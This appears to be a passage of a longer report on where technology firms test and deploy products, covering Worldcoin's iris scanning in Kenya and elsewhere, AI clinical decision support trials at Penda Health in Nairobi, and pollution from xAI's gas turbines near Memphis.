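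Many users felt cheated when no money came. "They robbed me of my money," a 32-year-old truck driver named Kudzanayi told BuzzFeed News. But Kenyans who had joined in 2021 and waited had tokens worth $132 in their accounts when the currency launched in July 2023, according to Quartz.

The complaints about consent were more serious. The terms and the consent form were long and in English, while most Kenyans speak Swahili. The form let the company use the images to train its software and share data with third parties, and the company would not say when it would delete the images. It promised translations and said it had no interest in anyone's identity, only in whether they had signed up before.

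### Kenya's regulator and the High Court

Unlike Arizona, Kenya had a law that covered the activity, the Data Protection Act of 2019, but the regulator's office was new. The regulator says it discovered the scanning in March 2022, after the pilot had been running for months.

The High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) sets out what happened next. In June 2022 the regulator told the company to restrict its use of Kenyans' data for 60 days or until it could give a clear legal basis. The company said in July that it had stopped scanning, but in September its lawyers told the regulator that the company would process sensitive data despite the instruction. The regulator nevertheless registered the company's German branch the next day and its American one in April 2023. In May it ordered both to stop collecting such data immediately.

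The scans continued. The July launch gave the tokens a market price, and large crowds of Kenyans queued to be scanned. On 2 August the interior ministry halted the project. By then more than 350,000 Kenyans had signed up, according to Fortune (2023). The company said it had paused "out of an abundance of caution" and to reduce crowding.

That month, five organisations took the project to court, including the Katiba Institute, which campaigns for Kenya's constitution. Only people whose data a company holds can complain to the regulator, but the judge let the organisations sue on the public's behalf. As with the Indian drug trials, this meant the people affected did not have to organise a case themselves.

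In May 2025 the judge ruled that the scanning had been unlawful because the project had not properly assessed the risks, had sent data abroad without the necessary safeguards and had not obtained valid consent. The judge described the tokens as a way of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". The company had argued that people took part voluntarily and were fully informed.

The judge's reasoning about the information was stronger than the reasoning about the payment. Operators sometimes accepted the terms on a user's behalf, which would make consent invalid in Berlin as well as in Nairobi. But if payment alone invalidated consent, a company could pay rich people for their data but would have to ask poor people to give theirs away. That would protect poor people from pressure but deny them money that many plainly wanted. A rule could instead let people take the money and delete their data later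 without losing anything.

The judge gave the company seven days to destroy the Kenyan data under the regulator's supervision. The regulator later said that all the iris scans from the 2023 enrolment had been deleted, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling*. Deleting the scans does not undo what the software has already learned from them, so the company may still benefit from them.

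### Spain and Indonesia

Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop scanning in March 2024, after complaints that it had scanned children, given people too little information and made it hard to withdraw consent. About 400,000 people in Spain had already taken part. The company stopped scanning and challenged the ban in court, but within days the court refused to lift it. In December 2024 the Bavarian regulator, which supervises the company for the whole European Union, ordered it to let users delete their data properly. The company appealed.

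Indonesia was one of the first pilot countries but did not suspend the project until May 2025, after public complaints. Biometric Update reported that the authorities were considering making the company delete the iris data of 500,000 people.

Kenya suspended the project seven months before Spain did and almost two years before Indonesia, and its court ordered the data deleted. This suggests that poor countries are not always unable to resist. But the company carried on for more than a year after the Kenyan regulator first objected, while it obeyed the Spanish order at once, most likely because it had more to fear in Spain. European law allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kenya became as hard to ignore as Spain only when its interior ministry stepped in.

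### Why Americans came last

World announced its American launch on 30 April 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return*). The announcement came more than three years after the pilot in Kenya, although the company is headquartered in San Francisco.

Strict regulation explains part of the order in which the company entered different countries. At the 2023 launch it withheld its tokens from Americans because the rules on cryptocurrency were unclear and regulators were suing other issuers. It entered the American market after President Trump's administration had become much friendlier to cryptocurrency. But it had also run early pilots in France and Germany, which have some of the world's strictest privacy laws, so it was apparently avoiding financial regulators more than privacy regulators.

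The company gave a technical reason for working in many places. Its chief executive, Alex Blania, said the Orb had to work in both Kenyan heat and Norwegian cold, and the company described its pilot countries as "representative of the world as a whole". But Kenyans were overrepresented among the people it scanned. Fortune (2023) put the total at about 2.1 million by the end of July, so the 350,000 Kenyans made up about a sixth, though Kenya has less than 1% of the world's population.

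The offer of money explains this much better than demand for the credential, which hardly any website accepted at the time. The claimants in the Kenyan case valued the tokens at about $50. That was more than 30 hours' pay for Facebook's moderators in Nairobi, who took home $1.50 an hour, but only a little over three hours' pay for the moderators in Phoenix. The company could therefore attract far more people in Kenya with the same payment. Poverty seems to explain why so many Kenyans queued, and the regulator's weakness helps explain why the scanning continued.

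It is also unclear whether Kenya's resistance pushed the project elsewhere. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin registers 200,000 Chileans in LATAM market push* describes the project arriving in Chile after the trouble in Kenya, but Chile had been in the pilot since 2021. The project also launched in 2025 in Taiwan, which is rich and has a capable government.

By late 2026 World was growing again. It raised $52.5 million in July (PYMNTS, *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*, 2026). In October it made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, though users still had to visit an Orb to prove they were human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). It also began offering its checks to banks and for AI agents, software that acts on a person's behalf (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to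 banking and AI agents*, 2026). Splice Today's *Sam Altman's Global Identity Dream Hits Resistance Everywhere but America* (2026) argues that the project now meets the least resistance in the United States, where six cities have Orbs.

Under the Kenyan ruling, World could return if it registered properly, assessed the risks and obtained consent without offering tokens. But if banks come to rely on its credential, people who refuse a scan could lose access to ordinary services, not just a few tokens.

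### Products that reach rich countries first

Most leading AI products are not released first in places like Kenya. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the European Union in July, after the Irish regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Meta's AI assistant reached Americans in 2023 and most of the European Union in 2025. OpenAI made ChatGPT available in most of the world at once. In these cases, Americans, who are richer and better able to sue than most people, were among the first to encounter the faults of new systems.

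Regulation still influenced the order, since Europeans waited longer than Americans with similar incomes. But the companies also wanted paying customers, worked mainly in English and knew their home market best. Companies sometimes try a product in a poorer country first for commercial reasons. OpenAI introduced a cheaper ChatGPT subscription in India in 2025, presumably because so many users there cannot afford the standard price.

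There seems to be no systematic record of when AI products reached each country, comparable to Miller and colleagues' study of new drugs. Such a record would need to separate tests from finished products, because the two may go to different places, and to include releases that went well. Uber's tests are famous because someone died, and World's scans because a court intervened, so these cases can't show how often companies take an unproven product to a lightly regulated place without incident.

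Both cases also involved physical equipment, cars that drove on streets and Orbs that scanned people in person, so each company had to choose particular places to operate and could leave when officials objected. A developer can release a chatbot in nearly every country on the same day. For such software, the languages the developer tested and how quickly it fixes the errors that users report in each country may be better evidence of who bears the risk than the order of release.

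## AI tools in Kenyan and Rwandan clinics

Local need explains tests of medical AI in Kenya much better than it explains why World scanned so many Kenyans' irises. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, and most of its patients see a *clinical officer*, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice but no medical degree. In early 2025, Penda and OpenAI tested whether software could catch these clinicians' mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports the results.

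### Green, yellow and red alerts

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the clinics' electronic medical records. When a clinical officer finishes typing the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, with instructions about Kenyan guidelines and local diseases. The answer usually comes back within three seconds. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer may open or ignore. A red window pops up for a possibly dangerous mistake, such as an unnecessary antibiotic. The officer has to acknowledge the warning before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

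Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians at each clinic, so whether a patient's visit involved AI depended on who was on duty. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a month of getting used to it, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

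Errors were still very common. The published figures imply a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it. The doctors judged only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, which can make the same care look better. Two doctors who read the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors and took part in the analysis.

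Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, and about six in ten did not answer. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' reports may be a poor guide to the quality of care, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely than others to seek help elsewhere.

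Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the comparison group, for which Penda ran the software without showing its output. It produced several red alerts that nobody saw. The other was a baby with low oxygen. The software recommended giving oxygen, but this was early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the software's advice caused harm.

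Hiding the alerts from half of the clinicians differs from withholding the hepatitis B vaccine from half of the babies in Guinea-Bissau. The vaccine was known to work, but nobody yet knew whether patients would be better off if clinicians followed the alerts.

### The randomised trial

A more rigorous trial began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which Nature Medicine published on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

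The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care or suffered harm, for example from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The effect probably changed direction because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The adjusted result was not statistically significant either, and is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

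The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It was also too small to rule out rare harms. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

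Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes and chose more appropriate treatments. Six family doctors registered in Kenya reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 195 cases, so ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than following bad advice.

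### Horizon 1000

In January 2026, five months before the trial's results came out, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a plan to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028. They committed $50 million in money, technology and technical support, an average of $50,000 per clinic. The plan starts in Rwanda, and Bill Gates said that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria would follow (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*).

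Africanews (2026) reported that Rwanda planned to test the technology in more than 50 clinics. In July, an article republished in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) still described the 1,000-clinic deployment as a plan and did not report how many clinics were already using the tools. Rwanda has only about 500 health centres (Resolve to Save Lives, *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools*), so much of the programme will probably have to happen elsewhere.

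*Horizon 1000* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the programme, did not name a particular tool, an authority that would approve it or anyone who would be liable for its errors. Rwanda's government supports the programme, but its support is not a regulatory review of a product. According to Africa Briefing, Rwandan officials have said that trained professionals will make the final decisions about diagnosis and treatment.

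Penda's experience suggests that installing the software will not be enough. In the first month of the 2025 study, AI Consult had no clear effect on treatment errors. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Penda already had reliable digital records and a team that could inspect thousands of the model's answers a day. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, pointed out at the World Economic Forum that many African clinics lack an internet connection and some lack electricity.

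### The shortage of health workers

Supporters of these programmes cite a shortage of staff. OpenAI puts sub-Saharan Africa's shortfall at about 5.6 million health workers. Gates has written that even the most aggressive hiring and training could not close the gap in the foreseeable future (The New Times). In July he told an audience in Rwanda that it would be "a great injustice" if AI mainly benefited rich countries (allAfrica, 2026). Two months later his foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI (allAfrica).

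For some patients, the alternative to AI is no care. The Global Fund uses software to read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in camps for Sudanese refugees in Chad, where there are no radiologists. Even if the software misses some cases, using it is better than leaving every X-ray unread, provided that patients with a positive result can get treatment.

In Nairobi, by contrast, Penda's patients were going to see a clinician anyway, so their care should be compared with what the same clinician would provide without the tool. The case for AI there is that it could improve the quality of care. Poor care is also a serious problem. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. But so far, the improvement in clinicians' recorded practice is clearer than any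 improvement in patients' health.

It is also uncertain whether such a tool relieves a staff shortage. In the 2025 study, the typical visit took about 16 minutes with AI Consult and 13 without it. A clinic with patients waiting would have to see fewer of them or work longer hours. In the later trial, the typical visit took 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may disappear as clinicians get used to the alerts. Hiring may achieve more than Gates suggests. Rwanda set out to quadruple its health workforce in four years and had almost done so after two, according to Cullinan.

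Sands gave another reason why AI might spread faster in poorer countries. He said that rich countries regulate it more and that elsewhere "there won't be the resistance" from people who feel that it has taken their jobs. He meant that nobody would object because the jobs are unfilled, so the weak resistance in this case comes from a need for staff. But he was talking about health workers, whereas patients bear the risk of a wrong diagnosis. Their ability to object depends on ethics committees, regulators and courts.

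### European data rules

Critics worry about data collection as well as mistakes. In *Accounting for EU external effects*, van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff (2026) argue that strict European rules encourage developers to collect health data in poorer countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa. Developers need large numbers of health records to build medical AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows the use of health data only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use good, representative data, but it doesn't require them to show that they obtained data from abroad ethically. A company could therefore gather records where enforcement is weak and sell the product in Europe.

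The argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives and an analogy with drug trials. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues do not measure how much African health data developers used before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. They acknowledge that the extent of the practice is "difficult to trace", because companies keep their sources and contracts secret. They also say that some of their examples, such as Facebook's free internet service in more than 20 African countries, may have little to do with European law.

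The legal gap may also be narrower than they suggest. The GDPR covers data that a company processes as part of the activities of its European offices, even if the patients live in Kenya. To avoid the regulation, a developer in Berlin that bought records from Nairobi would also have to keep the work outside its European operations.

If much data collection had moved to Africa, African patients should be better represented in health data by now. In Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes* (2026), Rennie Naidoo warns that patients in rural and poor communities may still be under-represented, and that most genetic research has used data from people of European ancestry. But companies may hold private collections that researchers never see, so this isn't conclusive. A better test would compare European developers with American ones, who can collect records at home under different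 rules. If European law is the cause, the Europeans' use of African data should have grown faster than the Americans' after 2018.

### Approval, liability and control

The ethics committee of Amref Health Africa, a Kenya-based health charity, approved both Penda studies, as did county authorities and the national science commission. For the first study, the committee accepted the general consent form that Penda's patients already sign. In the second, a trial, staff told patients about the AI tool and asked for written consent before the consultation, and 322 people declined.

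No medical device regulator assessed AI Consult. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that the tool was outside its remit. European law treats much medical software as a medical device, so a similar product might have needed a formal safety assessment there. American law exempts some software whose reasoning a clinician can check, so Kenya's position is not unusual.

Agweyu and colleagues write that clinicians kept full responsibility for managing their patients. That leaves open who would pay if the model's advice misled a clinician and a patient was injured. A clinical officer can hardly inspect GPT-4o for faults, and OpenAI has far more money to compensate a patient. India's rules for drug trials make the sponsor pay for injuries the trial causes, even if nobody was negligent. A similar rule for AI trials would ease the burden on both patients and clinicians.

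The trial had an independent safety board, which reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. The researchers set no threshold for how well or badly the tool could perform before the trial ended early. They said this was because the software advised clinicians and did not treat patients itself. That reason is less reassuring for a programme that aims to reach 1,000 clinics, where clinicians might come to rely on the advice. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a safer kind of test, also hosted by Rwanda, called a "silent" trial. Researchers check models' answers to health questions, including in the Rwandan language Kinyarwanda, before health workers use them with patients.

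Penda removed names and other identifying details before the notes went to the model. Until the trial's researchers publish an anonymised dataset, outside researchers who want individual patients' data need the agreement of both Amref's ethics committee and PATH, the trial's American sponsor. In Rwanda, the government manages a single record system that about 70% of health centres use, so it is in a strong position to set conditions. Its technology minister, Paula Ingabire, wants AI models trained on "our own data". Government control makes it harder for a foreign company to take the records and leave, though it does not guarantee that patients have a say.

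Penda's patients kept access to the tool after the trial, unlike many people who help test new drugs. Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest in 2026 and credits AI Consult with prompting a referral (Michigan Public, 2026). A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The model costs about four cents per patient, and Penda designed the tool so that it could switch to another company's model if OpenAI raised its prices.

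People in rich countries also use and test medical AI. American doctors use OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinical questions from published research, and 45 Rwandan clinicians are testing it and flagging its weaknesses, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting*. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a trial led by the University of Oxford, which found that chatbots did not help people make better decisions about symptoms than methods such as an ordinary web search. Penda had been treating patients in Nairobi since 2012 and built AI Consult for its own clinics, so it did not go to Kenya to avoid a stricter regulator. Need explains the location of its trial better than political weakness does. Horizon 1000 will be a harder test of that explanation, because its sponsors come from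 abroad and can choose which countries to work in.

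## The xAI data centre in Memphis

Unlike Penda's patients, who could refuse to join its trial, people in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, cannot choose whether to breathe the air around the data centres where Elon Musk's xAI trains its chatbot, Grok. xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, has powered the data centres partly with its own gas turbines, many of which had no air permit.

### What comes out of a turbine

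A data centre that takes its power from the grid pollutes the air mainly at distant power stations. But connecting a large one to the grid can take years, so some developers install gas turbines nearby to start sooner. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 companies were developing 189 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity to power American data centres directly, nearly twice as much as at the start of the year.

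A turbine burns gas at such a high temperature that nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the lungs. Nitrogen oxides also help form ozone and, over several hours, fine particles that can drift hundreds of kilometres. Incomplete burning produces formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, and the turbine also emits some fine particles directly.

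The most effective way to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions is *selective catalytic reduction* (SCR). The operator injects ammonia into the exhaust, and a catalyst helps the ammonia convert the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. This removes about 90% of the nitrogen oxides.

### An empty factory near Boxtown

In June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, announced that xAI was moving into a former Electrolux appliance factory. Some members of the city council learned of the project when the public did, because officials who had dealt with the company had signed confidentiality agreements. About four months after starting work, xAI had 100,000 AI chips running in the building, which it named Colossus.

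The factory is in an industrial area a few miles from Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood. Formerly enslaved people founded Boxtown after the Civil War and built some of their first houses from old railway boxcars. Boxtown already had a steel mill, an oil refinery and a gas-fired power station nearby.

Musk later explained that a new building would have taken too long, so xAI had looked for an abandoned factory in good condition. The local utility could at first supply only a small part of the electricity the company wanted, so xAI brought in turbines on trailers to make up the difference.

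xAI did not have permits for the turbines. County health officials believed that turbines staying for less than a year didn't need any. The civil rights organisation NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers, disagreed and announced in June 2025 that they would sue. EHN's *Elon Musk's xAI faces lawsuit over unpermitted gas turbines* reports that they alleged xAI had run 26 turbines illegally. The turbines had reportedly emitted more than 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which would make xAI one of the county's largest industrial sources.

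The Clean Air Act makes citizens wait 60 days between giving notice and suing. On 2 July, well before the 60 days were up, the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. Opponents appealed the permit, but it did require selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on all 15, which limits nitrogen oxides to two parts per million. The threat of a lawsuit probably helped, although xAI had already applied for the permit in January.

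Early measurements near this first site were inconclusive. A laboratory hired by the city tested the air at three places on two days in June 2025 and reported no dangerous level of any of the ten pollutants it looked for. But two days is a short test, and the laboratory did not measure ozone. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, using satellite data, reported that peak nitrogen dioxide near the data centre had risen by 79%. A few bad days can raise the peak, so this does not mean that residents were breathing 79% more nitrogen dioxide on average.

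Memphis also expected to benefit. The city decided to spend a quarter of its property tax from xAI, which the company is legally obliged to pay, in neighbourhoods within five miles of the site. The Chamber forecast several hundred jobs, but these were less certain. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* warns that such forecasts often include temporary construction work, which may go to people from elsewhere. But the benefits can be large. *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center* (Gault, 2026) reports that extra sales tax has already paid for a $50,000 bonus for teachers in the rural part of Louisiana where Meta is building a $50 billion data centre.

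### The Byhalia pipeline

Boxtown's residents had recently fought the Byhalia Connection, a 49-mile crude oil pipeline that two oil companies, Plains All American and Valero, wanted to build from Memphis into Mississippi. In 2020 a company representative told a public meeting that the route through south-west Memphis was "a point of least resistance".

This was a poor forecast. Residents formed a campaign group, landowners fought in court to keep the company off their property, and the city council prepared new restrictions. In July 2021 the companies cancelled the pipeline. They blamed the pandemic, which had reduced American oil production and may well have contributed. But the protests, the lawsuits and the council's plans had made the project slower and riskier just as it was becoming less profitable.

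xAI arrived three years later and met many of the same opponents, who could not stop it. The main difference seems to be what each company needed. A pipeline must cross many people's land, and a few determined owners can hold it up for months while everyone else organises. xAI needed one empty building in an area already zoned for industry. By the time residents knew enough to object, the company was installing its computers.

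### Why xAI chose Memphis

The empty factory, the gas supply and the nearby power station explain xAI's choice of location better than a search for people who would not resist, because the neighbourhood had just defeated an oil pipeline. It would help to know which other factories the company rejected, and whether any of them were near richer people.

The need for speed is less at odds with the political explanation than it first appears. A company racing to train the best AI model loses a great deal from delay, so by Hamilton's reasoning it has more reason than most to avoid opposition. It can choose a neighbourhood unlikely to object, but it can also tell few people in advance and start its turbines before any hearing on them. Weak oversight explains how quickly xAI could operate in Memphis much better than it explains why the company went there.

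Officials had put heavy industry beside Boxtown, a Black neighbourhood, long before xAI existed, and Electrolux built its factory there. Race may therefore have influenced the data centre's location even if xAI never considered it.

### Turbines across the state line

xAI soon needed more electricity for a second data centre in Memphis, Colossus 2. Its subsidiary MZX Tech put the turbines in Southaven, a suburb just across the border in Mississippi. On 29 July 2025, 27 days after the county issued its permit in Memphis, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it would need none in Southaven. The regulator considered the turbines mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. The first ones arrived in August.

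xAI kept its turbines in Memphis, so Southaven was mostly an expansion, although the dates suggest that the company moved to a more obliging state after meeting resistance in Tennessee. Qiang and colleagues also found that seven of the first eight units in Southaven had SCR. A company that moved to save money on pollution controls would be unlikely to start with its cleanest units. Mississippi's main attraction was probably that xAI could start without waiting for a permit. Most of the later units did not have SCR, and by July 2026 the fleet had a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts, more than any single American nuclear reactor.

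The nearest official monitor with recent nitrogen dioxide measurements was about 25 km away, so Qiang and colleagues used two satellites. They measured how much more nitrogen dioxide was in the air within 5 km of the turbines than in similar areas 10 to 20 km away. From April to July 2026, this excess was higher than on the same days in the previous two years, by about half of the earlier average level near the site. The increase was the most unusual among 656 urban locations in any year since 2020.

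The excess grew as turbines arrived, and it spread downwind. Two nearby power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it. The turbines are therefore almost certainly responsible.

About 116,000 people live in the area where nitrogen dioxide increased most, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. The table compares them with everyone in the two counties.

| | Non-Hispanic Black | Below the poverty line |
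|---|---|---|
| Most affected area | 76% | 27% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee (includes Memphis) | 52% | 18% |
| DeSoto County, Mississippi (includes Southaven) | 33% | 10% |

Satellites measure nitrogen dioxide throughout the lower atmosphere, not just in the air people breathe. The results do not show that the air broke any legal limit. To estimate the harm, Qiang and colleagues calculated how much nitrogen oxide the turbines emit and used a model to track the fine particles that form from it. They estimate 4.4 early deaths a year, valued at about $49 million. Using a more recent study of how particles affect health would nearly double the estimate. It leaves out ozone, childhood asthma and the particles that the turbines emit directly.

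Only about half of these deaths occur within 150 km of the site. South Memphis residents get most of the extra nitrogen dioxide, but most of the deaths are among people who live much farther away and have probably never heard of Southaven.

In xAI's favour, once sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, the turbines do about as much damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, which still burns coal. With SCR on every turbine, xAI could have had its quick power supply and done less damage per unit than an ordinary grid customer.

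### Why Mississippi did not require SCR

The turbines without SCR produce 78% of the fleet's electricity and 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Adding SCR to those turbines would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths. Whether it is worth the money depends on whose health a regulator counts and for how long. The table shows the value of the damage that SCR prevents on a new turbine, divided by the cost of the SCR, so it is worth buying when the ratio is above 1. The short-term Mississippi figures follow from the finding that counting every state multiplies the ratio by about 5.5.

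| Period counted | Damage in Mississippi only | Damage in all states |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Two years | 0.06 | 0.33–0.34 |
| 30 years | 0.27–0.29 | 1.49–1.62 |

SCR passes only in the bottom right corner. A turbine may run for 30 years, but Mississippi treats each one as temporary for about a year, and more than 80% of the deaths happen in other states. An official who considered only the effects on Mississippians during that year would see no reason to require SCR, even without any prejudice against Black residents of Memphis.

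Memphis residents cannot vote in Mississippi whether they are rich or poor, so this kind of political weakness has little to do with poverty. But the border runs beside mostly Black neighbourhoods, so in this case those neighbourhoods bear most of the local pollution.

In July 2026 Mississippi formalised the arrangement in an order with MZX Tech. The order bars new turbines after 15 July but does not limit total emissions. Under a September amendment, all the turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) must leave by the end of 2026, while most of those without it may stay until some time between March and July 2027. The turbines left in January will therefore be dirtier on average than the current set. xAI is also building a permanent power plant on the site, and the state does require SCR and continuous monitoring for that plant.

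### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in April 2026. In May it asked the judge to shut the turbines down until they had permits and pollution controls, but they were still running in September. The NAACP argued that the turbines were not mobile. Each weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

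The federal government then took xAI's side, much as Kenya's president had taken Sama's. The Justice Department asked the court in June to dismiss the case, and a month later said that the head of the EPA supported the request (Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*). The EPA had ruled that such turbines need permits to run, according to Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP alongside the Southern Environmental Law Center. After the judge refused to dismiss the case on 19 October, the department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the suit (Moltzen (2026), *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). xAI had also told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

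On 30 October Judge Debra Brown let the case continue. She accepted that Mississippi had told xAI the turbines were exempt but ruled that they were not mobile sources under the federal rules the state had adopted (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or what it should pay.

The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a whole year would cost at most about $45 million, close to Qiang and colleagues' $49 million estimate of the fleet's annual damage. If the court counted each turbine separately, the maximum would be far higher. But such penalties go mainly to the federal government, so residents would benefit more from cleaner air than from the fine. xAI has already had more than a year of electricity from the turbines, and if it wanted speed, it may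 consider a fine in 2027 acceptable.

The NAACP could sue because the Clean Air Act lets citizens enforce permit rules without proving discrimination. Residents who claim that racial bias influenced where a waste site was placed have had a much harder time in court. Southaven residents have also filed a proposed class action over the plant's noise, which they say has spoiled their suburb's "small-town charm" and lowered the value of their homes, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

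### Who lives near data centres

Two national studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about race. The Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI* (2026) covers 5,291 data centres and about 81,000 census tracts. Gault reports that, compared with white neighbourhoods in the same state, the odds of having a data centre were 2.2 times as high in majority-Black neighbourhoods, 2.6 times in majority-Hispanic ones and 4.2 times in majority-Asian ones. The racial differences remained after the researchers controlled for income, education, land costs and distance from power lines.

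However, Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, concluded that data centres are not systematically in poorer or less white places. They compared the average tract with a data centre to the average tract without one.

| | Opened 2010–2023 | Opened 2024–2025 | Planned 2026–2030 | Tracts without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | $95,000 | $113,000 | $92,000 | $86,000 |
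| In poverty | 14% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Rural | 8% | 22% | 41% | about 23% |
| People per square km | 1,534 | 610 | 383 | about 2,080 |

This table resolves much of the disagreement. The data centres that opened before 2024 are in tracts with noticeably fewer white residents, as the redlining study would suggest, while the planned ones are in whiter and more rural tracts. Gault adds that the redlining study distinguishes the huge new sites of companies such as Meta and Google, which are mostly in white rural communities, from smaller shared buildings in and around cities.

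Neither study suggests that developers seek out poor people. *2026 Data Center Impact Report* (2026) gives a median household income of about $89,000 in counties with ten or more data centres and $64,000 in counties with none. Loudoun County, a rich suburb of Washington, has 213 data centres. A political explanation also doesn't fit the high odds in Asian neighbourhoods well, since Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, has the second-largest number of data centres and a large, prosperous Asian population. Dhanaraj Thakur, who co-wrote the redlining study, doubts that developers choose communities of colour on purpose. He and his colleagues point out that data centres need power lines, which utilities often built through Black neighbourhoods.

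Both studies look at who lives in the same tract as a data centre, which does not reliably show who breathes its exhaust. The turbines for Colossus 2, for example, are in a different state from the computers. EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* uses a better measure, the population within a mile of data centres that the EPA regulates. These residents are disproportionately people of colour, though usually not poor, and their air is dirtier than average. Data centres tend to be near highways and other industry, so they may not have caused all of that pollution.

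Race may matter more for whether residents get a say. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* that majority-Black communities are far less likely to get a chance to comment before officials approve a data centre. In Augusta, Georgia, officials authorised a $2 billion project in 2022 without a public hearing. Zakiya Mabery, who had bought a house ten minutes' walk away, found out only afterwards. Residents can't oppose a project they have never heard of, so skipping the hearing weakens even a well-organised neighbourhood.

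### Where opposition succeeds

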